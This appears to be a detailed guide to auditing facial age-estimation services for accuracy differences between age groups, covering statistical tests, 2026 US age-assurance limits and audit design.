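A provider can also replace its model between two tests. NIST gives every submitted algorithm a version number, and its results show that a new version can widen or narrow the accuracy gap between age groups. Cloud services are less open, and of the three providers in the face-detection benchmark, only Microsoft indicated when it had released its model. Ganel and colleagues sent some photographs to a sample of services on two occasions and got identical answers. That rules out random variation and any update between those occasions, but the study took two years, so the services could have been updated at other times. Unannounced updates are a plausible reason why audits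 of the same product disagree, but outsiders can seldom prove this without version numbers.

### General-purpose models and specialised ones

Providers now also differ in the kind of software they sell. Some sell vision-language models, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, which are general-purpose AI models that accept both pictures and text and will estimate an age if asked. In *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared 12 of these models with 22 specialised ones that anyone can download. They used 400 photographs from AgeDB and 100 from each of seven other collections: UTKFace, IMDB-WIKI, MORPH, AFAD, CACD, FG-NET and APPA-REAL. In February 2026 they asked each general-purpose model to reply with a single whole number.

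The general-purpose models had an average MAE of 5.65 years, compared with 9.88 for the specialised ones. The best of each kind were closer, at 4.32 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 5.10 for MiVOLO. The specialised group contained no products from firms such as Yoti, so these results do not show that a general-purpose model would beat a commercial age check. The general-purpose models may also have had an advantage because 600 of the 1,100 photographs came from AgeDB, IMDB-WIKI and CACD, which contain pictures of celebrities. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise a famous person and use facts about their life to estimate their age.

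The team divided the photographs into 14 age groups, in steps of five years from 0–4 to 65 and over. All the models were least accurate for the youngest and oldest groups. Even the best general-purpose models were wrong by an average of 5 to 10 years for children under 5 and people over 65, compared with less than 3 years for people aged 20 to 34. For people aged 35 to 64, their errors were 4 to 6 years, while those of specialised models often exceeded 10. The researchers attribute the pattern to a shortage of babies and old people in online photographs, but they did not test this explanation.

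The result for small children is surprising, because all six algorithms in the 2024 NIST report had an MAE below 2.4 years at every age under 5. Wrong labels may be part of the reason. If a dataset lists a 35-year-old actor as 3, a correct estimate counts as a 32-year error in the youngest group, and a few such mistakes greatly raise the group's average error when it contains few real toddlers. Ren and colleagues acknowledge label errors, particularly in IMDB-WIKI. Gemini's MAE of 2.36 years on FG-NET also suggests that it can judge young children well. The groups are also small, averaging 79 photographs each, and the youngest probably has far fewer because MORPH, AFAD and CACD contain no one under 14.

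Four of the specialised models sort faces into eight or nine broad age classes instead of estimating a number. Their average MAE was 15.00 years, against 8.52 for ten networks that estimate age directly. The researchers blame the classes for most of this, and calculate that eight classes covering 0 to 100 cause an error of about six years by themselves. That seems too high. If ages are spread evenly over a class and the model returns its midpoint, the average error is a quarter of the width:

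12.5 / 4 ≈ 3.1 years

The largest possible error in such a class is six years, and the average is smaller, so something else must also have gone wrong. One of the four models, FaceXFormer, classified half of all adults as under 18, which rounding cannot explain. Broad classes cause particular problems at the top of the scale. If a tester scores "60 or over" as 70, the result for an 85-year-old woman counts as a 15-year error even though the model chose the right class.

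### Does one provider have a larger gap than another?

Suppose an auditor sends photographs of 100 young adults and 100 old people to two services. Service A's MAE is 1.5 years higher for the old people, with a standard error of 0.6 (p = 0.01). Service B's is 0.9 years higher, also with a standard error of 0.6 (p = 0.13). The auditor cannot conclude that only A has an age gap, or that A's gap is larger than B's, because the two gaps differ by only 0.6 years and the auditor has not yet tested that difference.

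The right test compares the gaps directly. The differences between two services' errors on the same photographs, which a rank test can compare between age bands, also give an interval in years. If d is service A's absolute error minus service B's, then

D = (average d for old people) − (average d for young adults)

standard error of D = √( s²_old / n_old + s²_young / n_young )

95% interval = D ± 1.96 × standard error

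where s is the standard deviation of d in a band and n is the number of people in it. D equals A's gap minus B's. If the interval excludes zero, the gaps differ at the 5% level. If the two services' absolute errors on the same photograph have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error in this example is 0.54 and the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.7 years. A could have a considerably larger gap than B, or a slightly smaller one. Had the auditor sent different people's photographs to each service, the interval would have been wider, from −1.1 to 2.3.

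When errors are very skewed or some people appear several times, resampling is safer than the formula. Hanaoka and colleagues used resampling for their comparison of glasses. The auditor would draw people at random from each age band, allowing repeats, and recalculate D using all of their photographs. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the D values forms the interval.

Two services can also look alike because both have statistically significant accuracy gaps between age groups, when one gap is half a year and the other is five years. With hundreds of thousands of photographs, both gaps would be significant.

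A gap between age groups can be statistically significant for one provider and not for another even when the two gaps are nearly the same size. In the face-detection benchmark, the odds of error were higher for people of 60 and over than for children under 3, by 38% for Amazon and 30% for Google. After the worst-case allowance for repeated copies of each photograph, only Amazon's gap remained significant. Amazon's odds ratio (1.38) divided by Google's (1.30) is 1.06, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.5 if the two results are treated as independent. That interval includes 1, so there is no good reason to say that Amazon's gap was larger than Google's.

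## When does a significant difference matter?

A p-value depends on the number of people in each age band as well as the size of the gap. A gap too small for any user to notice can be highly significant in a very large audit, and a gap that matters can fail to reach significance in a small one. Suppose a service's signed errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an SD of five years. Its MAE is about four years, and its absolute errors have an SD of about three years.

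Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 people in each of two bands and finds that the MAE is 0.05 years larger in the older band. The standard error of this gap is 3 × √(2/100,000), or 0.0134 years, so z is 3.7 and p is about 0.0002. The gap would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 28 pairs of eight bands, even though it is only 18 days.

Now suppose that the auditor has 30 people per band and the true gap is 1.5 years, half a standard deviation. The power, or chance of a significant result, is approximately

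power = P(Z > critical value − gap / standard error)

where Z follows the standard normal distribution. The standard error is 0.77 years, so the gap is 1.94 standard errors. At a significance level of 0.05, the critical value is 1.96 and the power is 49%. At the Bonferroni limit for 28 pairs, the critical value is 3.12 and the power is only 12%. An 80% chance of detecting the gap would require about 63 people per band at the first level and 126 at the second. For a gap of one year, the numbers are about 140 and 280.

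These figures are for a comparison of averages and would differ somewhat for a rank test. With either test, finding "no significant difference" in a small sample of old people is weak evidence that a service is as accurate for them as for everyone else.

### Do rank tests take care of unequal sample sizes?

When the two error distributions are identical, the exact rank-sum test keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% for age bands of any size. This is one argument for using rank tests when the bands differ greatly in size. However, Karch's simulations showed that the rate can rise above 5% when the smaller band has the more scattered errors.

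Power is a different matter, because it depends mainly on the smaller band. If the auditor keeps the 30 old people but tests 1,000 young adults, the power to detect the 1.5-year gap rises from 49% to 77% at the 0.05 level. A million young adults would raise it only to 78%. For two bands of n₁ and n₂ people with equal spreads, the equivalent size per band in a balanced test is

2 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

A test comparing 1,000 people in one age band with 30 older people in another has only about as much power as a test with 58 people in each band. Choosing a different statistical test can't make up for having so few older people.

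### What should accompany the p-value?

The most useful addition to a p-value is the gap in years with a confidence interval. In the audit of 100,000 people per band, the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.08 years, so the gap is real but tiny. If the audit of 30 people per band found a gap of 0.5 years, the interval would run from −1.0 to 2.0 years. That gap would not be significant (p = 0.52), but the service could still be two years less accurate for old people.

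An auditor who uses a rank test can also report the Hodges–Lehmann shift, which is the median of all the differences between an error in one band and an error in the other. In the invented example with six people per band, there are 36 differences between the errors at 65 and over and those at 40–49. They range from −2.3 to 9.4 years. The middle two are 3.2 and 3.3, so the shift is 3.25 years.

With six people per band, the exact rank-sum test is significant at the 0.05 level when five or fewer of the 36 pairwise differences have the opposite sign to the rest. The test's interval for the shift therefore runs from the sixth-smallest difference to the sixth-largest, or from 0.3 to 6.5 years. If the worst error in the older band had been 40 years instead of 11, the shift would still be 3.25 years, but the upper end of the interval would rise to 33.9 because the sample is so small.

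The shift describes the whole gap only if the older band's errors have the same distribution as the younger band's, moved up by a constant. Absolute errors usually become more scattered as they grow, so a ratio often fits better. To estimate it, the auditor divides each error in the older band by each error in the younger band and takes the median. In the example, the older band's errors are about 1.9 times as large, with an interval of 1.1 to 3.8.

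The probability of superiority can be calculated without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution, but it has no units, so it doesn't show how large a gap is in months or years. If errors in both age bands were normally distributed with equal spreads, a gap of half a standard deviation would give a probability of about 0.64, whether the standard deviation was three months or three years. The 18-day gap would give 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected with no gap.

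### Showing that two bands are close enough

A provider that wants to claim equal accuracy needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a margin, Δ, which is the smallest gap that would matter. The null hypothesis is then that the gap is at least that large in one direction or the other, and the provider has to supply enough evidence to reject it. With D for the observed gap and SE for its standard error, the test finds the bands equivalent at the 0.05 level if

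D − 1.645 × SE > −Δ and D + 1.645 × SE < Δ

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two conditions is a one-sided test at 0.05. The table applies a one-year margin to the two audits above and to an invented third.

| People per band | Observed gap | P-value for a difference | 90% interval | Gap smaller than one year? |
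|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.05 years | 0.0002 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Yes |
| 30 | 0.5 years | 0.52 | −0.8 to 1.8 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 1.5 years | Below 0.0001 | 1.3 to 1.7 | No, larger |

An ordinary significance test would have found a significant difference between age groups in the first audit but not in the second. The equivalence test shows that the difference in the first audit is small enough to accept, while the result for the second is inconclusive.

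With a one-year margin and only 30 people per band, the second audit could not have shown equivalence, because even an observed gap of zero would have had a 90% interval of ±1.3 years. An 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 155 people per band if the true gap is zero, and about 450 if it is half a year.

The auditor has to fix the margin before the test. Otherwise, an auditor who saw the interval of −0.8 to 1.8 could choose a margin of two years and declare the study a success, and could do the same with almost any small study by choosing a wide enough margin.

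### How large a gap matters?

The right margin depends on what the user does with the estimate. Suppose a museum sorts visitors into ten-year age bands. If ages are spread evenly over each band and errors stay below ten years, the share of visitors placed in the wrong band is the MAE divided by ten. An MAE of four years instead of three therefore raises that share by 10 percentage points. A museum that could tolerate a difference of only five percentage points between age groups would need a margin of half a year. NIST measured a gap of 0.55 years for Incode between adults over 50 and those under 31 on immigration-office photographs, which would slightly exceed that margin.

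A margin in years of MAE is a poor guide at an age limit. Suppose a service's estimates for 17-year-olds have normally distributed errors with an SD of four years. If the challenge age is 25, a 17-year-old passes when the estimate is at least eight years too high.

| Bias at 17 | MAE | Wrong-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| +2 years | 3.6 years | 6.7% |
| +3 years | 4.0 years | 10.6% |
| −2 years | 3.6 years | 0.6% |
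| −3 years | 4.0 years | 0.3% |

When MAE increases by less than half a year, the wrong-pass rate rises by more than half if the service overestimates age and falls by half if it underestimates age. An equivalence test with a one-year margin could classify all four cases as equivalent.

### Why do laws set limits at given ages?

A law requiring that error rates not differ significantly between age bands would work badly. A service that wrongly passed 30% of both 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds would comply, while one that wrongly passed 0.1% of 13-year-olds and 5% of 17-year-olds would not. Providers could also avoid a significant result by testing fewer people. Recent US rules instead limit the wrong-pass rate at each age.

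New York's attorney general issued such limits on 28 July 2026 under the SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalised social media feeds for minors. They take effect on 25 January 2027, according to Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*. An accredited third party must test and certify each method every year, as the law firm ZwillGen explains in *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026).

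Meta accepted similar limits for Facebook and Instagram in a settlement with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories. A federal judge signed the judgment on 26 August 2026, and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The agreement, which the digital-rights group EFF (2026) quotes at length, sets limits of 3% for ages 13–15 and 10% for ages 16–17 on age checks that Meta licenses from other companies or that work in the same way. Methods that Meta develops itself have looser limits, and the one for ages 13–15 remains looser after two years. Press reports often give the 3% and 10% figures without this distinction.

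| Age | New York | Meta, licensed methods, within 1 year | Meta, own methods, within 1 year | Meta, own methods, within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| 8–12 | 1% | – | – | – |
| 13 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 14–15 | 2% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 16 | 8% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| 17 | 15% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The dashes appear because the settlement deals separately with children under 13, whose accounts Meta must find and delete. Both sets of limits apply to facial age estimation, document checks and other methods.

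Limits are higher for older teenagers because very low error rates are technically harder to achieve for them than for younger children. The NYC Health Department (2025) supported New York's tiers for this reason. New York's limits are stricter than the settlement's up to age 16 but looser at 17.

When a limit applies to a whole age band, the result can depend on the mix of ages in the sample. If a licensed method wrongly passed 6% of 16-year-olds and 13% of 17-year-olds, it would wrongly pass 9.5% of a sample split equally between the two ages, which meets Meta's 10% limit. It would fail if more than 57% of the sample were 17. New York avoids this problem by testing 16- and 17-year-olds separately.

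Neither approach prevents large differences among people of the same age. The Health Department objected that a method could meet New York's proposed 15% limit for 17-year-olds overall while far exceeding it for one sex or ethnic group. NIST's test results support this concern. Rijo reports that, with a challenge age of 25, one algorithm wrongly passed 6% of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa.

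Separate error limits for different ages are still unusual. The Age Verification Providers Association, an industry body, calls New York "a notable exception" in its *International Standards*. The association has proposed defining the UK's "highly effective" standard as stopping more than 95% of 16- and 17-year-olds and more than 99% of younger children, which would mean wrong-pass rates below 5% and 1%.

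International standards take a broader approach. IEEE's *What Are the Indicators of Confidence for Online Age Verification?* describes how the engineering body's standard 2089.1 matches four levels of accuracy to the risk of a service, but mentions no error limits for particular ages. Biometric Update's *ACCS partners with IEEE on certification program for 2089.1 age assurance standard* lists five characteristics in the rival ISO/IEC standard: functionality, performance, privacy, security and accessibility. ISO/IEC's *Age assurance systems Part 3*, a further part of that standard still in draft, covers metrics for comparing systems, according to its abstract.

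### The missing limit on adults

An operator can meet almost any limit on wrong passes by raising the challenge age, but the check will then misclassify more adults as minors. The Meta settlement does not limit the share of adults misclassified this way, as EFF points out, though it does require an appeals process. New York's final rules require testers to measure this share but do not limit it either, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*.

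Rescorla and Cooper (2025), two researchers at the institute, had warned about this at the proposal stage in *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. They cited Australian test results in which Yoti's check rejected 53% of 18-year-olds, 50% of 19-year-olds and 32% of 20-year-olds, but nobody aged 22 or over. Photo ID does not help everyone, since about 15% of Americans aged 18 and 19 had no valid government-issued photo ID in a 2020 survey. Rescorla and Cooper proposed a limit on the share of users who cannot prove their age by any of the methods on offer. The attorney general had argued that operators already have an incentive to let adults through, but they replied that operators also have to pay for each extra method.

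### Testing a service against a limit

A wrong-pass rate below the limit in a sample does not prove that the true rate is below it. To show this, the tester takes the limit itself, c, as the null hypothesis. If x of n teenagers pass wrongly, the service meets the limit at the 0.05 level when

Σ C(n, i) × cⁱ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to x

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The sum is the probability of seeing x or fewer wrong passes if the true rate were exactly at the limit. This gives the following requirements:

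| Limit | Smallest sample that can pass, with no wrong passes | Most wrong passes allowed among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Sample too small |
| 1% | 299 | 4 |
| 2% | 149 | 12 |
| 3% | 99 | 20 |
| 8% | 36 | 65 |
| 10% | 29 | 84 |
| 15% | 19 | 131 |

A licensed method at Meta could therefore wrongly pass no more than 20 of 1,000 teenagers aged 13–15 (2%) to demonstrate that it meets the 3% limit. A method whose true rate was 2% would achieve this only about 56% of the time. Testing about 1,600 teenagers would raise that chance to 80%. New York's limit for children under eight is the hardest to verify. Few services are likely to mistake a six-year-old for an adult, but demonstrating a rate below 0.1% requires testing almost 3,000 children without a single wrong pass.

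A regulator who had to prove a breach of the 3% limit at the same significance level would need at least 40 wrong passes among 1,000. Any result from 21 to 39 proves neither compliance nor a breach, so a rule should state which side has the burden of proof.

New York's proposed rules called for samples large enough to give "statistically significant results", based on the state's population. Rescorla and Cooper objected that statistical significance has no meaning when a tester measures a single rate. They are right if the tester is only measuring the rate, but a significance test makes sense once there is a limit to compare it with. They also noted that a sample's precision depends on its own size, not the population's. They recommended requiring a stated margin of error at a stated confidence level.

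However, a single margin of error would not suit every age. Measuring a rate of 15% to within two percentage points takes about 1,225 people at the 95% confidence level, which is reasonable for 17-year-olds. The same margin would be useless for children under eight, because it is 20 times the 0.1% limit for that group.

The tester also needs a rule for estimates between the legal age and the challenge age. Suppose that, of 1,000 17-year-olds, a service estimates that 100 are 25 or over, 500 are between 18 and 24, and 400 are under 18. If the tester counts the middle group as refused, the wrong-pass rate is 10%, within New York's limit of 15%. If the tester treats that group as inconclusive and leaves it out, the rate is 100/500, or 20%, and the service fails. Rescorla and Cooper found the proposed rules unclear on this point and argued for calling such results inconclusive, so that wrongly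 refused adults would get another way to prove their age.

Inconclusive results matter for minors too. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the final rules let an operator presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other knowledge that the user is a minor. The proposed rules had a second test, which required at least one method to keep wrong passes and inconclusive results combined within the same limits. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026) reports that certification under the final rules still includes this "total accuracy minimum".

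Testing each method separately can still understate how often the whole system wrongly passes people. If two methods each wrongly pass 15% of 17-year-olds, independently of each other, and a 17-year-old refused by one can try the other, the chance of getting through is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. Both methods would be within New York's limit for that age. The Knight-Georgetown Institute therefore recommends that future rules also set limits for a platform's full set of methods.

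## How should an audit be designed?

Most mistakes in an age audit happen before testing, when the auditor chooses the people, the photographs and the rules for excluding some of them. The procedure below follows a hypothetical auditor who wants to know whether a service is less accurate for people aged 65–79 than for those aged 30–44.

### Write the protocol

The auditor first publishes a dated plan that states the question, the age bands, the main measure, the planned comparisons and the rules for excluding photographs. Otherwise the auditor could move an age-band boundary after seeing the results. For CACD, a collection of celebrity photographs, Athar and colleagues give SwinAge's bias as −4.9 years for people aged 50–62 and −8.8 years for people aged 60 and over. Both figures are correct, but an auditor free to choose between them could nearly double the reported bias by using the older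 band.

Both bands need an upper limit, because errors rise steeply in very old people and a few 90-year-olds could account for much of the error in a band of "65 and over". The main measure here is the MAE, but for a service that enforces an age limit it would be the wrong-pass rate at each age. To set the sample size, the auditor needs a pilot with 20 or 30 people per band to see how much the errors vary. The pilot photographs should stay out of the final analysis.

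### Choose the people

The auditor needs a documented date of birth for each person and a date for each photograph to calculate the person's age when it was taken. If the dates of birth come from several sources, such as passports and people's own statements, the auditor should report results separately for each source, as Athar and colleagues recommend. They also suggest comparing each person's records over time, since conflicting dates of birth reveal an error without further checks.

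The auditor needs to recruit enough people in every group the report will discuss. The Indian test set contained 283,515 photographs but only 42 photographs of 26 transgender people, too few to report separate results for them. An auditor who wants to report on women aged 65–79, for example, needs to set a quota for them.

Ready-made collections seldom meet all these requirements. One of the most careful is Sony AI's FHIBE, which Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, describe as 10,318 photographs of 1,981 paid adults who gave informed consent. It has three drawbacks for an age audit:

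- Participants reported their own ages, and Sony could not verify them.
- Older people are under-represented.
- The terms forbid using the photographs to evaluate tools that perform "biometric categorisation". This may cover software that sorts faces by age, so an auditor should get Sony's written permission first.

Participants can also withdraw their consent, after which every user must delete the old version of the collection. Auditors should therefore record which version they used, and a repeat of the audit may include slightly fewer people.

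The photographs should be of similar quality in every age band. Puc, Štruc and Grm tested open models on two collections of photographs in *Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Deep Age Estimation Models*. One model's MAE was 1.1 years larger for women than for men on APPA-REAL but less than 0.1 years larger on UTKFace. The ranking of racial groups also changed between the collections. They concluded that pose, lighting and image quality probably mattered more than race, and called for common quality standards across groups. The simplest way to meet such a standard is to photograph everyone with the same phone, in the same room and with a neutral expression. The results would then apply only to those conditions, so an audit of a supermarket checkout should use the checkout's camera.

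### Use one photograph per person

Photographs of one person tend to produce similar errors, because someone who looks young for their age does so in most pictures. If every person has m photographs, and the errors on two photographs of the same person have a correlation of ρ, then

effective sample size = number of photographs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With six photographs each of 100 people and a correlation of 0.6, the 600 photographs carry as much information about the average error as 150 people with one photograph each. An analysis that treated them as 600 people would calculate a standard error half the correct size, and about 33% of its tests would be significant at the 5% level when no gap existed. Taking more photographs of the same people helps little, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 167 people with one photograph each.

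The safest design uses one photograph per person, chosen at random if several are available. Extra photographs are still useful for studying variation within a person. An auditor who keeps them can average each person's absolute errors and analyse that single value. Averaging the estimates first would be a mistake, because overestimates and underestimates would cancel out. Everyone should also have the same number of photographs, because averages vary less than single errors and a rank test could detect that difference in spread.

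The alternative is to resample whole people, keeping all the photographs of each person drawn. This also works if someone appears in both age bands, for example in pictures taken at 44 and 66. The errors on those two pictures are related, so the ordinary two-group tests do not apply, but resampling by person keeps them together.

### Check the terms and the price

AWS's terms (2026), last updated in May, allow customers to benchmark its services. Anyone who does so must give AWS all the information needed to replicate the test, and include it in any publication. That information may include the test photographs, so participants' consent should cover sharing them. Under AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* (2024), customers must also give any notices and obtain any consents required by biometric privacy laws, on AWS's behalf as well as their own. These terms name laws in Illinois, Texas,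 Washington and California. FHIBE's recruiters excluded residents of the same four states, possibly because of those laws.

Face++'s *Terms of Service* are harder to reconcile with an audit. They require the people pictured to consent explicitly and to let Megvii store their photographs and use them for its own research, including to update its algorithms. FHIBE's licence prohibits nearly all use of its photographs for training, so sending them to Face++ would probably breach it. Customers who stop using Face++ must delete all data obtained from the platform, including backups. Read literally, this would stop an auditor from keeping the estimates that support a published result. The auditor should ask for a written exception before starting.

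The calls cost very little. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, face detection, which includes the age range, costs $0.001 per image for the first million images a month. Sending 1,600 photographs, or 200 people in each of eight age bands, would cost $1.60. Face++ offers 500 free detection calls a month, so running the same test for free would take four months. Paying for the calls avoids the risk that the model changes in that time.

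The main expense is recruiting people. Collecting the FHIBE photographs cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total was about $380 per person, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. A small audit with one photograph per person would need far less annotation and legal work, but recruiting people and checking their documents would still cost much more than the calls to the age-estimation services.

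### Send the photographs and record every call

For each call, the auditor should save the complete response, the date and time, the model version if the provider gives one, the options selected, and the image file's size and format. Ganel and colleagues used uncompressed bitmaps in their 2022 study, but had to send high-quality JPEGs to services that did not accept bitmaps. They also published the month they tested each service.

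NIST's public record is a good model for recording dates and versions. It lists the date of each update to the NIST report and the developers that update covers. According to Biometric Update, Dermalog's 003 is the company's fourth entry under NIST's numbering. Cloud services are less predictable. AWS promises only reasonable efforts to announce scheduled maintenance, and Face++ reserves the right to change its service without notice.

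To reduce the effect of an unannounced update, the auditor can send the photographs in random order, so that a change halfway through affects all the age bands about equally. The auditor can also send the same 50 control photographs at the beginning and end of the test. If the estimates differ, the service has probably changed or its output varies at random. Sending some controls twice within a minute would help to distinguish the two. It is best to repeat the whole test after an update.

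### What if the service returns no age?

Some photographs will produce no estimate, and the auditor needs to record why. The service may have found no face, or the call may have failed for a technical reason such as a lost connection. Face++, for example, returns an error once a customer has used up the month's free calls. If the auditor sends all the younger people's photographs first, most of these errors will fall among the older people's photographs and could be mistaken for failures to detect older faces. The auditor should repeat calls that failed for technical reasons, but treat "no face found" as a result.

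Leaving such photographs out can hide a gap. Suppose that each band has 200 people, and the service returns an age for all the younger people with an MAE of four years. It returns no age for 40 of the older people, whose photographs are slightly blurred, and has an MAE of four years for the other 160. The two bands appear equal. If the service had been wrong by an average of nine years on the 40 blurred photographs, the older band's MAE would have been

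(160 × 4 + 40 × 9) / 200 = 5 years

and the gap one year. Nobody can know the missing errors, but the share of missing estimates is itself a result, 20% against 0%. Regula, a company that sells age checks, calls this share "failure to process" and points out that such failures push users into slower fallback checks.

A rank test can include the missing estimates by ranking them as tied with each other and worse than any error in years. If the other errors have the same distribution in both bands, this raises the probability of superiority from 0.5 to 0.6 and gives a rank-sum p-value of about 0.0005. Because this analysis combines missing estimates with inaccurate ones, an audit should report it in addition to the ordinary analysis.

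Photographs can also go missing before the audit starts. Athar and colleagues removed pictures from public collections when their software could not find a face or its main features. An auditor who downloads a collection cleaned this way may never see the hardest photographs.

### What if the bands differ in more than age?

A confounder is something other than age that differs between the bands and affects the error. Sex is a clear example. For old people with neutral expressions, the average MAE of the 21 services that Ganel and colleagues tested was 9.23 years for women and 7.05 for men. If 80% of the older band were women, its MAE would be

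0.8 × 9.23 + 0.2 × 7.05 = 8.79 years

With 20% women it would be 7.49 years. The 1.3-year difference comes entirely from the choice of people.

The effect on the gap depends on both bands. For middle-aged people with neutral expressions, the averages were 5.36 years for women and 4.62 for men.

| Women in the middle-aged band | Women in the old band | MAE, middle-aged | MAE, old | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
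| 20% | 80% | 4.77 | 8.79 | 4.03 |
| 50% | 50% | 4.99 | 8.14 | 3.15 |
| 80% | 20% | 5.21 | 7.49 | 2.27 |

The best remedy is to recruit the same mix of people in every age band. If the photographs already exist, the auditor can instead match each older person with a younger person of the same sex who has the same expression and type of photograph. Matching is easy to explain but wastes data. To get equal numbers of women and men from a band of 80 women and 20 men, the auditor would have to discard the photographs of 60 women.

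Weighting keeps everyone. Each person's weight is the desired share of their group divided by its actual share, so each woman in that band counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a person and each man as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted MAE is then the one for an equal mix. The cost is precision, because the result depends heavily on 20 men:

effective sample size = (Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²) = 100² / 156.25 = 64

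A permutation test can also take sex into account. The auditor shuffles the age-band labels among the women and separately among the men, then recalculates the gap, and does this 9,999 times. The p-value is the share of all 10,000 gaps, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one. Every shuffle keeps the same number of women and men in each band, so a difference in sex mix between bands cannot by itself produce a small p-value. If people have several photographs, all of a person's photographs must get the same label in each shuffle. The test gives a valid p-value, but the auditor still needs matching or weighting to estimate the gap in years.

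Regression can handle several confounders at once. With sex as the only one, the model is

absolute error = b₀ + b₁ × old + b₂ × woman + b₃ × old × woman

where "old" and "woman" are 1 if true and 0 if not. The 2022 averages give b₀ = 4.62, b₁ = 2.43, b₂ = 0.74 and b₃ = 1.44. The gap between old and middle-aged people is therefore 2.43 years for men and 2.43 + 1.44 = 3.87 for women. Without the last term, the model would give one gap for both sexes and hide this difference. Resampling again gives more reliable intervals than the standard formulas.

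These methods work only if the age groups overlap in the types of photograph they include. If all the older people's photographs come from passports and all the younger people's are selfies, no calculation can separate the effect of age from the effect of the type of photograph. The auditor would need some selfies of older people and some passport photographs of younger ones.

An audit can also adjust for too many variables. Suppose older people wear glasses more often and glasses make a service less accurate. An audit of whether older customers get worse estimates should leave glasses out of the model, because the customers will be wearing them. A developer who wants to know why the estimates are worse should include them. Wrinkles should never be in the model, since they are part of what makes a face look old.

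### When should age be a continuous variable?

An age band of 30 to 44 groups a 44-year-old with a 30-year-old but separates them from a 45-year-old. If the auditor has exact ages for at least a few hundred people spread over the whole age range, describing the error as a smooth function of age is often better. A straight line is too simple because errors can fall and then rise with age, as Incode's did between the ages of 45 and 85 in the NIST tests.

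A generalised additive model fits a flexible curve f instead, by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ (absolute error − f(age))² + λ × ∫ f″(a)² da

The first part measures how far the curve is from the observed errors, and the second measures how sharply it bends. If λ is zero, the curve follows every accidental bump in the data, and if λ is very large, it becomes a straight line. Software usually chooses λ from the data, for example by estimating how well each curve would predict the service's errors on new people. The model can also include sex and facial expression, with separate curves for women and men if the sample is large enough.

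The curve shows where accuracy starts to decline, and one test of whether it is flat can replace 28 comparisons between bands. The curve is least reliable at the ends of the age range, where there are few people. Narrow bands are unreliable for the same reason. In Athar and colleagues' results on FG-NET, the bias for people aged 60 and over was −14.1 years, but that band contained a single photograph, which was badly mislabelled. A plot of the curve should therefore show its confidence interval and mark the age of every person tested.

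Age bands are still useful when a law sets limits for particular ages, when a dataset records only age ranges, or when the sample is small. They also suit rank tests, which compare whole distributions of errors, while this kind of curve describes only the average error. A good audit can use bands for the comparisons in its protocol and also publish the curve.

### The analysis, step by step

These functions are in the standard distributions of R and in the Python libraries SciPy, pandas and NumPy unless the table names another package.

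| Step | R | Python |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the people and missing estimates in each band | `table` | `pandas.crosstab` |
| 2. Reduce the data to one absolute error per person | `aggregate` | `groupby` |
| 3. Calculate the bias, SD, MAE and median absolute error | `aggregate` | `groupby` |
| 4. Test all the bands together | `kruskal.test` | `scipy.stats.kruskal` |
| 5. Compare the planned pairs | `brunnermunzel.test` (brunnermunzel) | `scipy.stats.brunnermunzel` |
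| 6. Correct the p-values | `p.adjust` with `"holm"` | `multipletests` with `"holm"` (statsmodels) |
| 7. Resample people to get an interval for each gap | `boot` (boot) | `scipy.stats.bootstrap` |
| 8. Shuffle the bands within each sex | `wilcox_test` with sex as a block (coin) | `groupby` and NumPy's `permutation` |
| 9. Fit a curve for age | `gam` (mgcv) | `LinearGAM` (pyGAM) |

Step 1 has to come first because R's `kruskal.test` drops missing values without a warning. SciPy's version returns no result by default if any value is missing, which is less convenient but safer.

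The report should give the size of the gap before the p-value, together with the dates of the test and the number of missing estimates. With invented results, the main finding could read:

> In tests on 2–4 November 2026, the service's mean absolute error was 1.4 years larger for people aged 65–79 than for people aged 30–44 (95% interval 0.8 to 2.0 years; Holm-adjusted p < 0.001 for three planned comparisons). The mean absolute error was 5.3 years for the 291 older people and 3.9 years for the 298 younger people who received an estimate. The service returned no age for nine of the 300 older people and two of the 300 younger people.
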